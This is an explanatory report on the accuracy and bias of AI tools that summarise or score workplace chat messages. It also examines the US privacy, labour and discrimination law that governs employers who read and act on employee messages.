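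1 − 0.971²⁰ ≈ 44%

All three assistants also did worse on informal design meetings than on parliamentary sessions, which is a bad sign for chat.

For *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, wrote of conversations between a person and a chatbot. They found at least one invented or distorted detail in 70% of the summaries, and 30% left out at least one whole turn of the conversation. The standard was strict, since putting two remarks in the wrong order counted as a distortion. Most kinds of error affected only one sentence of a summary.

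In 21% of the summaries, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact. For example, "Ruth told Owen that Martin had blamed the team" accurately reports an accusation. Shortening it to "Martin blamed the team" treats the accusation as proven, which could be unfair to Martin.

Models can invent feelings as well. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) describes summaries of conversations in which a chatbot had made a mistake. Some of the summaries mentioned the user's distress, though the conversation showed no sign of it. A report on morale would be especially prone to this error. None of these studies gives a separate rate for missed sarcasm.

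### When a few complaints become the general mood

The best evidence on overgeneralization in AI summaries comes from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for claims broader than those in the originals, such as "the treatment helps patients" where the original reported that it had helped a certain share of trial participants.

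DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the instructions, while the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by medical experts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary.

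The most common change was from a stated quantity to a whole group, much like turning "two of eight people objected" into "the team is frustrated". But the percentages don't carry over to chat, because a scientific paper normally gives its sample size, while a chat thread doesn't show how many people stayed silent. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a change from past to present tense as an overgeneralisation, and the models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025. Their research is a good reason to check chat summaries for this error, but it can't show how common the error is there.

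Summaries can also make the opposite error and play down minority views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model that summarised 1,000 opinions represented these views less well than the rest. A report might therefore present two complaints as a company-wide mood or leave them out. Employers could reduce both risks by requiring the model to state how many of the people who posted made each point, and then checking some of the counts. Microsoft's compliance summaries avoid the problem because they cover one message at a time.

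### Whose messages the software misreads

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that software rates some dialects as more hostile than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early research, in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. This dialect has its own consistent grammar, which includes forms such as "he ain't got no car".

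Emotion labels have the same problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared models' emotion labels with human labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of the dialect, it used only the judgements of African Americans who spoke it. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 25% of the tweets that people didn't consider angry if they had few or no dialect features, and in 60% if they had many. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger less often overall, but still did so 2.8 times as often for the dialect, and it missed joy four times as often. Only three of the annotators spoke the dialect, and the tweets were more than ten years old, so the figures may not hold for office chat.

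*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six models labelled the sentiment of tweets in African American English and of the same tweets translated into standard English. Depending on the model, the label changed in 15% to 53% of pairs. The translation may account for some of these changes, but for Gemma 3, the most consistent model, about 13% of labels still changed when the researchers kept only pairs where the translation seemed reliable.

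Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, scored African American English 1.8 times as high on average as Standard American English. If an employer flags every message above a certain score, it will flag more harmless messages from people who write in the dialect, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

The evidence is less consistent for people writing in a second language. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) tested six models on 145 pairs of emails, each pair consisting of an email by a learner of Japanese and a native speaker's rewrite with the same content. Every model rated the learners as less competent and less warm. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.62 points out of five lower on competence and related qualities, a slightly larger gap than Japanese readers gave. But *Native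 Design Bias* (2024) found that models did better on subjective classification tasks with text from non-native English writers, partly because they often judged native writers' ratings to be more positive than the writers intended.

Newer models are better in some respects. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test messages. Each model's accuracy on hateful messages and its accuracy on harmless ones averaged above 95%. Most of the models' apparent tendency to flag harmless remarks about particular groups disappeared when the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named.

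But two of the models missed abuse of women more often than the same abuse of other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They tended to treat "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike. Giving them a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A workplace tool with this fault could miss harassment that the employer bought it to find.

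More capable systems can also widen the accuracy gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested five systems in 11 languages. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from similar but harmless ones in nine languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. A multinational company could buy a better tool and still get almost random flags for some of its offices.

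The choice of product matters too. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that moderation systems handled reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves) so differently that customers couldn't get consistent treatment just by switching systems.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a tool that treats every group alike can produce mostly false alerts if it is looking for something rare. Suppose a company's staff send 50,000 messages a day, of which 10 are real threats. A tool that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would produce 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones each day.

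true alerts = 10 × 90% = 9

false alerts = 49,990 × 1% ≈ 500

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

The tool correctly clears 99% of harmless messages, but there are so many that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the threats. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 17 hours to check one day's alerts. After fifty false alerts, the reviewer might read the next ones less carefully.

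| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 2 hours |
| 0.018% | 9 | 9 | 50% | 36 minutes |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold makes the job manageable for one person, but about 85% of the people flagged have still done nothing wrong, and the tool still misses one threat a day. Employers can often lower the false-alarm rate by raising the score needed for an alert, but they usually miss more threats as a result.

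If a tool that scored 95% on HateCheck wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary messages, the company would get about 2,500 false alerts a day. The real rate would probably be lower, because HateCheck includes harmless messages chosen to look hateful, while most office chat is about routine matters such as invoices.

Bias gives some groups of employees more than their share of false alerts. Suppose one group sends 5,000 of the day's 50,000 messages in a dialect the tool misreads, and the tool wrongly flags 2% of that group's messages but 1% of everyone else's. The group would get about 100 of the 550 false alerts, or 18%, though it sends only 10% of the messages.

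Christopher To of Rutgers told *Human Resources Director* that employers should ask vendors for their tools' false positive and false negative rates. He said employers should have outsiders verify the figures if possible and check them for each protected group. Employers also need to estimate how common the misconduct is among their own staff, because a tool that is useful for detecting a common problem could be nearly useless for a rare one.

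### Why mood scores don't show causes

The specialists Green interviewed said that a falling mood score doesn't show its cause, because many events can produce the same score. Ruth's team might score badly because of Martin's deadlines, layoffs at the client, or a server failure that has everyone typing "error" and "broken".

The team's average mood score can fall even if nobody's mood has changed. If eight people's scores add up to 26, the average is 3.25. When the most cheerful member, who scores 5, goes on holiday, the other seven scores add up to 21 and the average drops to 3.0. Martin might then call an unnecessary meeting about morale.

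Unlike a score, a model that reads the messages can report the reasons people give. A summary could include Ruth's view that Martin is to blame, but she may be wrong about why the rest of the team is unhappy. To test her explanation, the employer could ask the others, or compare her team with similar teams whose deadlines hadn't moved.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Vendors can fairly reply that human reviewers also make mistakes. In the research by Orita and colleagues, the Japanese readers judged the learners' warmth more harshly than any of the models did. Dorn and colleagues found that annotators who didn't speak African American English saw more disgust in tweets with many dialect features than annotators who spoke it. Replacing the software with a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect wouldn't solve the problem.

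The reply is weaker for written summaries, because the medical experts' summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's research didn't make significantly broader claims than the articles they summarized. Biased software can also affect every message in the company, while a biased reviewer affects only the messages they read.

The other defence is that links let a reader check a summary against the original messages. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) offers some support for this. In an experiment it describes, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources made people trust right and wrong answers alike.

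But most people don't open the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States. When a page had a Google AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits. Many were probably looking up something trivial, and a manager deciding whether to discipline someone has more reason to check.

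Asking people to check may not be enough, however. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even on ChatGPT, where they checked most, the students clicked on about 12% of the references and moved the cursor over about 22%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample was tiny, but *VizCopilot* (2025) reports similar behavior with workplace software. Participants checked a company chatbot's answers less when a question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple.

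Requiring human review of the output therefore protects Ruth only if the reviewer opens the messages, which some managers have no right to do. Links also can't show what a summary left out, because they lead only to messages it used. In the thread about Friday's deadline, a link on "Priya will finish by Friday" would take the director to her message, which includes her condition about the testing, but not necessarily to Martin's offer to do the testing. To find omissions, someone has to read at least a sample of the conversation.

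## When does United States law let an employer read employee messages?

An employer can usually read what its staff write on a chat system it provides, including their direct messages. The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, broadly bans obtaining other people's messages, but its exceptions cover most of what employers do on their own systems. Those exceptions seldom cover an employee's personal account. Some states also require consent from everyone in a conversation or a notice to staff, and plaintiffs are now suing AI companies under the consent laws.

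### Messages in transit and in storage

Two parts of the Act matter here. Which one applies depends on when the employer obtains the message.

The Wiretap Act covers messages in transit. Section 2511(1)(a) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). An offender may also have to pay damages and the victim's legal fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the Act, *Privacy*.

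The Stored Communications Act covers messages held by a service. Section 2701(a) (*Unlawful access to stored communications*, U.S. Code) bans anyone from deliberately accessing a communication service without authorisation and obtaining a stored message. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or to further another crime or civil wrong.

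Both parts have exceptions for consent and for service providers:

| | Wiretap Act | Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Section 2511(2)(d): one party to the message agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is a crime or civil wrong | Section 2701(c)(2): a user of the service authorises access to a message from or to that user |
| Service provider | Section 2511(2)(a)(i): the provider's staff may intercept messages as a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property | Section 2701(c)(1): the provider authorises the access |

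The provider exception is much wider for stored messages, which a company can search on its own system without any particular reason. To intercept messages in transit, the company needs a reason connected with running or protecting the service, and a chart of staff morale would be hard to justify that way. An employer that wants to scan messages in transit would therefore normally rely on consent, which it can get by having staff agree to a monitoring policy.

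### Why a company system usually falls within the exceptions

The leading case on employers' own systems is *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (Ambro, 2003). Richard Fraser sold insurance for Nationwide as an independent agent. In 1998, Nationwide learned that he had drafted letters to two competitors, asking whether they would be interested in taking over the policyholders of dissatisfied agents. The company searched its main file server for his email, decided that the emails confirmed his disloyalty, and ended his contract. Fraser claimed the real reason was that he had reported the company to Pennsylvania's attorney general.

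The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected Fraser's claims under both parts of the Act. It held that Nationwide hadn't intercepted his email, because an interception has to happen while a message is being transmitted. Every federal appeals court that had considered the point agreed. The search of his stored email fell within the exception in section 2701(c)(1) because Nationwide administered the system that held the messages. The court read that exception as covering all searches by a service provider, so the motives Fraser alleged did not affect his email claim.

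Slack holds the messages in a Slack workspace, whereas Nationwide held them on its own server. *Fraser* doesn't settle whether an employer that rents a chat system counts as its provider. The employer can still argue that Slack is a provider and authorises the access when it approves an export. But section 2702 also restricts what Slack may hand over. A company that offers a communication service to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of messages unless an exception applies. Consent from the sender or recipient is enough. Consent from the subscriber, here the employer, is enough only for a "remote computing service", one that stores or processes data for a customer.

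The Ninth Circuit appeals court applied this distinction to Arch Wireless, the pager company in the US Supreme Court case *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). Arch had given a Californian city transcripts of messages that police officers sent on pagers the city paid for. The Ninth Circuit classed Arch as a communication service rather than a remote computing service, and held that it had broken the law even though the city was its subscriber. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. Slack both delivers and stores messages, so either label could fit. The label matters much less if Ruth has agreed to a policy that allows her employer to obtain her messages, because either kind of service may disclose messages with the sender's consent.

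### Public employers and the Fourth Amendment

The Supreme Court did review whether the city had violated the Fourth Amendment, the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The amendment restricts government, including government employers, but not private companies. It would therefore apply if the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read a lecturer's DMs, but not if a private company read Ruth's.

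Jeff Quon was a police sergeant who kept exceeding his pager's monthly limit. His chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so the department obtained transcripts of two months of messages. In the first month, Quon sent or received 456 messages during working hours, and no more than 57 were about work. Some of his messages were sexually explicit. The department allegedly disciplined him.

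The Court unanimously ruled for the city. A search by a public employer is reasonable if the employer had a good work-related reason to start it and the search was not excessively intrusive for that purpose. The city wanted to check its contract, limited the search to two months, and removed the messages Quon had sent off duty before the internal investigation began. The Ninth Circuit had listed less intrusive methods, such as asking Quon to black out his personal messages, but the Supreme Court held that an employer doesn't have to choose the least intrusive one. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Employees' Right to Privacy in Their Electronic Communications* (2010) explains that the justices did not decide which of two older tests applies to public employees, because the city would have won under either.

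A public employer would have a weaker case than the city had in *Quon* if it gave a model every DM from the past five years and asked what staff were upset about. The search would have no comparable limit on dates or people and would probably collect a great deal of off-duty conversation. The employer could reply that a model's summary exposes less than having a person read every message. *Quon* doesn't resolve that argument, and the Court warned against drawing broad rules about new technology from the case.

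Employees of private companies have to rely on other law, including the federal statutes. In many states they can also sue for invasion of privacy, but they generally have to show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

### What a written policy can change

A clear monitoring policy weakens employees' expectation of privacy. The city had told its staff to expect no privacy when using its computers, and police lieutenant Steven Duke later told officers that the policy also covered pager messages. The Supreme Court said that employers' policies "will of course shape the reasonable expectations of their employees", especially when employers communicate them clearly.

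A manager's assurances can complicate this. Duke also told Quon that he didn't intend to audit anyone's messages if they paid for their extra usage, and Quon paid. Quon's lawyers argued that this promise overrode the written policy. The Court didn't decide the point, but said it would have to ask whether Duke had, or appeared to have, the authority to make it. The same problem could arise if Martin assured his team that nobody reads DMs. Ruth would have some reason to believe him, but her employer could answer that a line manager can't change company policy.

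A policy also can't remove every protection. Marina Stengart, a nursing manager in New Jersey, used a company laptop to email her lawyer through a personal, password-protected account. According to the ABA Journal's *NJ High Court*, she then left her job, sued her employer, Loving Care, and returned the laptop, and the company's lawyers read the emails. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency, Inc* (Rabner, 2010), New Jersey's Supreme Court held 7–0 that she could reasonably expect those emails to stay private and that the company's lawyers had broken an ethics rule by reading them without alerting her, as Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rules That Employees Retain Privacy and Privilege* reports.

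The court examined Loving Care's policy closely, which Jones Day's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Detailed Notice in Employer Electronic Communications Policies* (2010) took as a sign that employees may keep some privacy where a policy isn't clear and explicit. But clearer wording wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the court said it would refuse to enforce even an unambiguous policy that let an employer read an employee's emails with her lawyer (Gordon, Savage and Sanlate, *New Jersey Supreme Court Rules E-Mails Exchanged Between Employee and Her*).

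The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts and concerns confidentiality between lawyers and clients, which the law protects unusually strongly. It wouldn't protect Ruth's complaint to Owen. If she wrote to her own lawyer from her company's Slack account, she would have a weaker argument than Stengart, who used a personal account.

### Why personal accounts are different

An employer that enters an employee's personal account needs real authorisation from the service provider or a party to the messages, because the employer is neither of these.

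Brian Pietrylo, a server at a Houston's restaurant in New Jersey, created an invitation-only MySpace group. In his first post, he described it as a place to vent about work "without any outside eyes spying" (Hochberg, 2008, *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group*). A colleague, Karen St. Jean, showed the group to one manager and later gave her password to other managers who asked for it. She testified that she wouldn't have given it to someone who wasn't a manager, and that she thought she "probably would have gotten in trouble" if she refused.

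Managers used the password to read the group, and the restaurant dismissed Pietrylo and another server, Doreen Marino. A jury found that managers had entered the group without authorisation five times. In her 2009 opinion, *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (Hochberg, 2009), the trial judge upheld the verdict because the jury could reasonably infer that St. Jean had acted under pressure. Pietrylo received $2,500 for lost wages and Marino $903. Both sides had agreed that punitive damages would be four times those amounts:

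total = 5 × ($2,500 + $903) = $17,015

The servers won under the Stored Communications Act. They had dropped their wiretap claims once it became clear that nobody had intercepted messages in transit, and they lost their separate claim for invasion of privacy.

The case would have been different if St. Jean had volunteered the messages, because section 2701(c)(2) lets a user authorise access to messages meant for that user. If Ruth complained to Owen from her personal email account, Owen could choose to show the email to Martin, but Martin couldn't lawfully guess Ruth's password or pressure Owen for his.

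Employers have sometimes argued that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover an email the recipient has already opened, because it is no longer in "electronic storage". Mintz's *Employers Accessing Employees' Personal Email Account* (2017) describes a case in which the court let an employee's claim proceed although she hadn't alleged that her emails were unopened. Even a strong claim may bring little money. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but three federal appeals courts have held that a person must prove some actual loss to get it, according to internetcases' *Can a party recover statutory damages under the Stored Communications Act*. An employee who was spied on but kept her job might have no such loss.

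### Whether live AI processing changes the answer

Under *Fraser*, giving archived messages to a language model isn't an interception, because their transmission has already ended. The human resources director who wants to know why three people resigned would have the same federal defences whether a model or an analyst summarised the export.

Tools that process messages as staff write them are harder to classify. If an archiving product copies Ruth's DM from Slack's storage a moment after Owen receives it, her employer can argue that *Fraser* still applies. A tool that holds a message and inspects it before delivery looks much more like a wiretap. Anthropic's inference hooks, which send a prompt to the employer's server before Claude answers, are hard to classify for the same reason. Employees would still have to overcome the consent exception. Federal law requires only one party's consent,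 so Ruth's agreement to a monitoring policy could cover her DMs to Owen and her messages to a client.

Plaintiffs are trying to narrow that exception, which doesn't apply if someone intercepts a message in order to commit a crime or civil wrong. In one current complaint, they argue that breaking a state privacy law counts. But Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the wrong must be independent of the interception. A company that records a call only to summarise it could reply that it had no separate wrongful purpose.

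### State consent laws and the suits against AI vendors

About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone in at least some kinds of conversation to consent. In such a state, Ruth's consent wouldn't cover the client she was writing to. But these laws don't necessarily apply to archived messages. For example, Fraser's claim under Pennsylvania's parallel law failed along with his federal one.

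Most of the recent lawsuits have been brought under California's Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 bans unauthorised interception of messages in transit, and section 632 bans recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless all parties consent. A business can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, so liability depends largely on whether its AI vendor counts as a third party.

Courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under the "extension" test, the vendor is treated as its customer's tool unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, it is a third party if it is able to use the conversation that way, whether or not it does. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test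 in a suit against ConverseNow, whose software answers calls to Domino's. She relied partly on the vendor's statements that it used millions of live conversations to improve its system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

Plaintiffs suing Otter.ai, which makes a meeting note-taker, allege that it recorded, transcribed and used their conversations without their consent. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims continue in August. Bleicher and Landis describe three more suits, against SoundHound, Granola and Google.

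| Suit | Product | Main allegation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Agent that takes phone orders | It recorded a Domino's customer and used calls to improve its service | Claims under sections 631 and 632 survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025 |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Meeting note-taker | It recorded and used conversations without everyone's consent | Federal and California wiretap claims and an Illinois voice-data claim may proceed; the judge dismissed computer-access claims but allowed amendment (August 2026) |
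| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Agent that takes phone orders | A Chipotle customer heard that her call would be recorded, but not that an AI company would use it | Complaint filed in California state court (October 2026) |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Note-taker with no visible bot | Other people in the meeting can't consent to software they don't know is there | Complaint filed in federal court (October 2026) |
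| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Google switched on AI features that analysed private messages without consent | Dismissed in July 2026; the plaintiffs have amended their complaint |

Judges have mostly decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. None of these reports describes a final finding that a company broke the law. Holland & Knight (2026) found in May that many, but not all, of the recent rulings on generative AI had favoured plaintiffs.

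The Google suit is the closest to workplace chat, because it concerns written messages as well as meetings. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or explained how that access had harmed them. An employee would often have the same difficulty, since an employer that summarises DMs needn't show her which ones it used. The judge also held that the Google plaintiffs couldn't seek an order to stop the processing, because they could turn the features off, whereas Ruth can't turn off an export.

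The suits matter more to chat vendors that use customers' messages to improve their own products. A plaintiff would quote terms like the one that lets Salesforce train some of its models on Slack data unless the customer opts out. But to win under section 631, the plaintiff would still need to show that someone read the messages in transit. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports that in November 2026 a judge let a customer's California wiretap claim against a laser hair removal chain continue because her allegations plausibly met this requirement. The same requirement would be an obstacle for an employee whose employer had downloaded last year's DMs.

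Employees may also have trouble showing that their conversations were private. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that Judge Lee found several plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. A worker who has signed a monitoring policy would have a harder time showing this than a stranger on a call, so the people with the best claims over workplace AI may be clients, suppliers and job applicants who talk to the company without having seen its policy.

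### State laws that require notice

Four states require private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. These laws generally don't require employers to get permission, though some employers must have staff acknowledge the notice.

| State | Who must be told | When and how | Penalty | Does it clearly cover AI analysis of stored chat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Employees whose phone, email or internet use the employer monitors | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 after that | No. Continuous scanning probably counts, but a later search of an archive may not |
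| Connecticut | All employees whom the monitoring may affect | In writing beforehand, with the types of monitoring, and on a posted notice | The same maximums as New York | No. It covers collecting information about communications, but only "on an employer's premises" |
| Delaware | Employees whose phone, email or internet use the employer monitors | Either each day they use the employer's email or internet, or once with their acknowledgement | $100 per violation | No, for much the same reason as New York |
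| Maine | Current employees and job applicants | Before surveillance begins, then in writing at least once a year; applicants during the interview process | $100 to $500 | No, though its reference to surveillance in general makes continuous analysis a natural fit |

New York's law has been in force since May 2022. Maine's, the newest, has a July starting date and covers public and private employers, according to Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*. Maine's law also lets employees refuse to install an app on their own phones if the employer wants it for surveillance.

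Green cautions that a Slack analytics tool may trigger New York's law, or the similar laws in Connecticut and Delaware, depending on what it collects. How it collects the messages matters too. Scoring each day's messages is monitoring in the ordinary sense, and a DM is probably an electronic "transmission" under the New York and Delaware laws. The laws less clearly cover the human resources director's one-off export. Slack stored those messages to run the chat system, and the employer could argue that it only consulted its own records. Employees could reply that reading everyone's messages for signs of discontent is monitoring, however old the messages are.

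Connecticut's definition of monitoring mentions employees' communications directly, but the phrase "on an employer's premises" doesn't clearly apply to someone who works at home and whose messages are on Slack's servers. The state also lets employers monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect unlawful conduct or a hostile workplace and expect the monitoring to produce evidence. New York and Delaware exempt processes that manage the volume or type of email and internet traffic solely to maintain or protect the system, which would include a spam filter but not a morale report.

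Even where a notice law clearly applies, Ruth may learn very little from the notice. Employers using New York's standard wording tell staff that their electronic communications may be monitored at any time and by any lawful means. An employer could have given her that notice in 2022 and introduced AI summaries in 2026 without changing the notice. Connecticut requires employers to describe the types of monitoring, so employees there have a better argument that the notice should specifically mention AI.

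### Employees' rights under California's privacy act

California has no equivalent notice law, but the California Consumer Privacy Act gives employees of larger businesses more useful information. All of the Act's rights have applied to employees since January 2023. It covers for-profit companies that do business in the state and have yearly revenue above about $26.6 million, and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. The Act is separate from the Invasion of Privacy Act and applies whether or not anyone intercepts a message.

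Under section 1798.100, the employer must tell staff what categories of their information it collects, why it collects them, and how long it keeps them or how it decides how long. It must do this before or when it collects the information, and must give a new notice before using the information for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. If Ruth's employer had told staff that it archived chat to meet legal duties, and then started scoring their mood, she could argue that it needed to tell them first.

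She could also ask for the personal information the employer holds about her. The employer normally has 45 days to answer and can take another 45 if it explains the delay. The Act treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, so her request could cover a mood score or a summary of her grievances as well as her messages. This is the closest American law comes to giving her a right to see what the software has inferred about her. But the employer can withhold material that would infringe other people's rights, such as Owen's private replies, and her request wouldn't cover a true aggregate report, which isn't personal information.

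The Act also gives extra protection to the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages when the business wasn't the intended recipient. Ruth meant her DM for Owen, but it's uncertain whether a Slack DM counts as a "text message". If it does, she may be able to limit some uses of it, such as inferring her characteristics. She can also ask her employer to correct or delete information, although it can refuse deletion for several reasons, including a legal duty to keep records.

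From January 2027, regulations under the Act are due to add notice and access rights when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as promotion and dismissal. The regulations would not cover a manager who reads an AI summary but actually uses his own judgement to decide.

Employees mostly can't sue to enforce these rights, because the Act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. Ruth would have to complain to California's privacy agency or attorney general and wait for one of them to act.

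## What limits does United States law put on analysing messages and acting on the results?

An employer that may lawfully read its employees' messages can still break the law through what it searches for or by punishing someone for what it finds. Federal labour law protects conversations about pay and working conditions. Other federal laws forbid discrimination and retaliation based on what a summary reveals. In 2026, California, Colorado and Connecticut also passed laws on automated tools at work.

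### Conversations about pay and working conditions

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to organise, bargain collectively and take part in other concerted activities to help or protect one another. Section 8(a)(1) bans employers from interfering with that right. The Act covers most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, but excludes government staff, independent contractors and supervisors. It would therefore protect Ruth but probably not Martin.

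The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides these cases, defined concerted activity in two *Meyers Industries* decisions in the 1980s. An employee must act with or on behalf of other employees, not purely for herself, though trying to start group action also counts. Ruth's DM to Owen is a borderline case. "I'm done covering for him" may be only a grumble between friends, which the Act doesn't protect. She would have a much better claim if she had added "Let's all go to HR on Monday". Messages about pay are easier to classify because the Board has treated conversations about wages as concerted by their nature, although at least one federal appeals court has questioned that approach.

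Employers may watch protected activity that employees carry out openly, as long as they do nothing out of the ordinary to observe it. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board applied this rule to email. It said an employer could monitor its own system, but not increase monitoring during a union campaign or focus it on protected conduct or union activists. In 2019 the Board overruled that decision's main holding, which had given employees a right to use company email for organising. The surveillance rule comes from older cases and doesn't depend on that right.

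Suppose Martin asks his AI assistant, "Who on my team has been discussing pay?" He is asking for a list of people engaged in protected activity, which looks much more like focusing on protected conduct than coming across the messages while catching up on a channel. His employer could argue that he only read what his staff had posted in front of him, because the assistant can draw only on conversations he can already open. The case against the employer would be stronger if a human resources director put the same question to a model that had an export of everyone's direct messages, since those employees had not spoken openly. The Board doesn't appear to have decided a case about a question typed to an AI assistant, so both assessments are predictions.

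The same reasoning applies to Mimecast's suggested alert for negative messages about salary, whereas Anthropic's Smart Reports block questions about pay and union activity.

An employer can also break the law by creating an impression of surveillance, even if it has watched nobody. The test is whether a reasonable employee would assume from what the employer said or did that it had been monitoring protected activity. If Martin told Owen, "I hear you and Ruth have been comparing salaries", without explaining how he knew, Owen might well conclude that someone was reading his DMs, even if Martin had only guessed. Martin would be less likely to break the law if he said truthfully that Priya had mentioned it, or if the conversation had taken place in a channel that the whole team reads.

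A summary can also become evidence if the employer later dismisses someone. Under the Board's *Wright Line* test (1980), the Board's lawyers must show that protected activity was a motive for the dismissal, which normally requires proof that the employer knew about the activity. A report listing Ruth among the staff who discussed pay would supply that proof. Her employer could then argue that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she won, the Board could order her employer to reinstate her with back pay, but it couldn't fine the employer.

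### The general counsel's memo and its withdrawal

The Board's general counsel works as a prosecutor and decides which cases to bring. The Board members act as judges, and their decisions are binding unless a federal court overturns them. A memo from the general counsel tells the agency's regional offices what to investigate and argue, but it doesn't change the law.

On 31 October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then the general counsel, issued a memo on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She proposed that the Board presume a violation if an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. The employer could then argue that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. Even if that need outweighed employees' rights, she wanted the employer to tell staff which technologies it used, why, and what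 it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

The Board hadn't adopted this test when William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025. Under Abruzzo's test, an employer that used a tool to score the mood of every message in the company would probably have had to justify it. The existing cases instead require someone to show that the employer did something out of the ordinary, created an impression of surveillance or otherwise coerced its staff. That is harder to show for a tool that treats all messages alike than for Martin's question about pay.

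The withdrawal left the Board's own decisions on surveillance in place, but it matters in practice because employees can't take a section 7 claim to court themselves. Ruth would have to file a charge, normally within six months, and the general counsel's office could decline to pursue it. She would also have to find out about the search first.

### What a summary tells the person who decides

Federal law bans employers above a certain size from discriminating on grounds including race, sex, pregnancy, religion, national origin, disability and age. A manager accused of this can often reply that he didn't know. If Ruth had told only Owen that she was pregnant, Martin could hardly have passed her over for that reason. Once he reads in a summary that "Ruth expects to be away from March and has hospital appointments", he loses that defence. Reading the summary doesn't break the law, but if he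 then promotes someone else, he may have to convince a jury that her pregnancy played no part in the decision.

An employer can also be liable for acting on a false summary. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, unless the supposed impairment is both minor and expected to last six months or less. If a model misread Ruth's jokes about "losing my mind" and reported a serious mental illness, her employer could be liable for demoting her because of it, even though she was well. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015) that an employer can break the law by rejecting someone to avoid accommodating a religious practice, even if it only suspects that she needs the accommodation.

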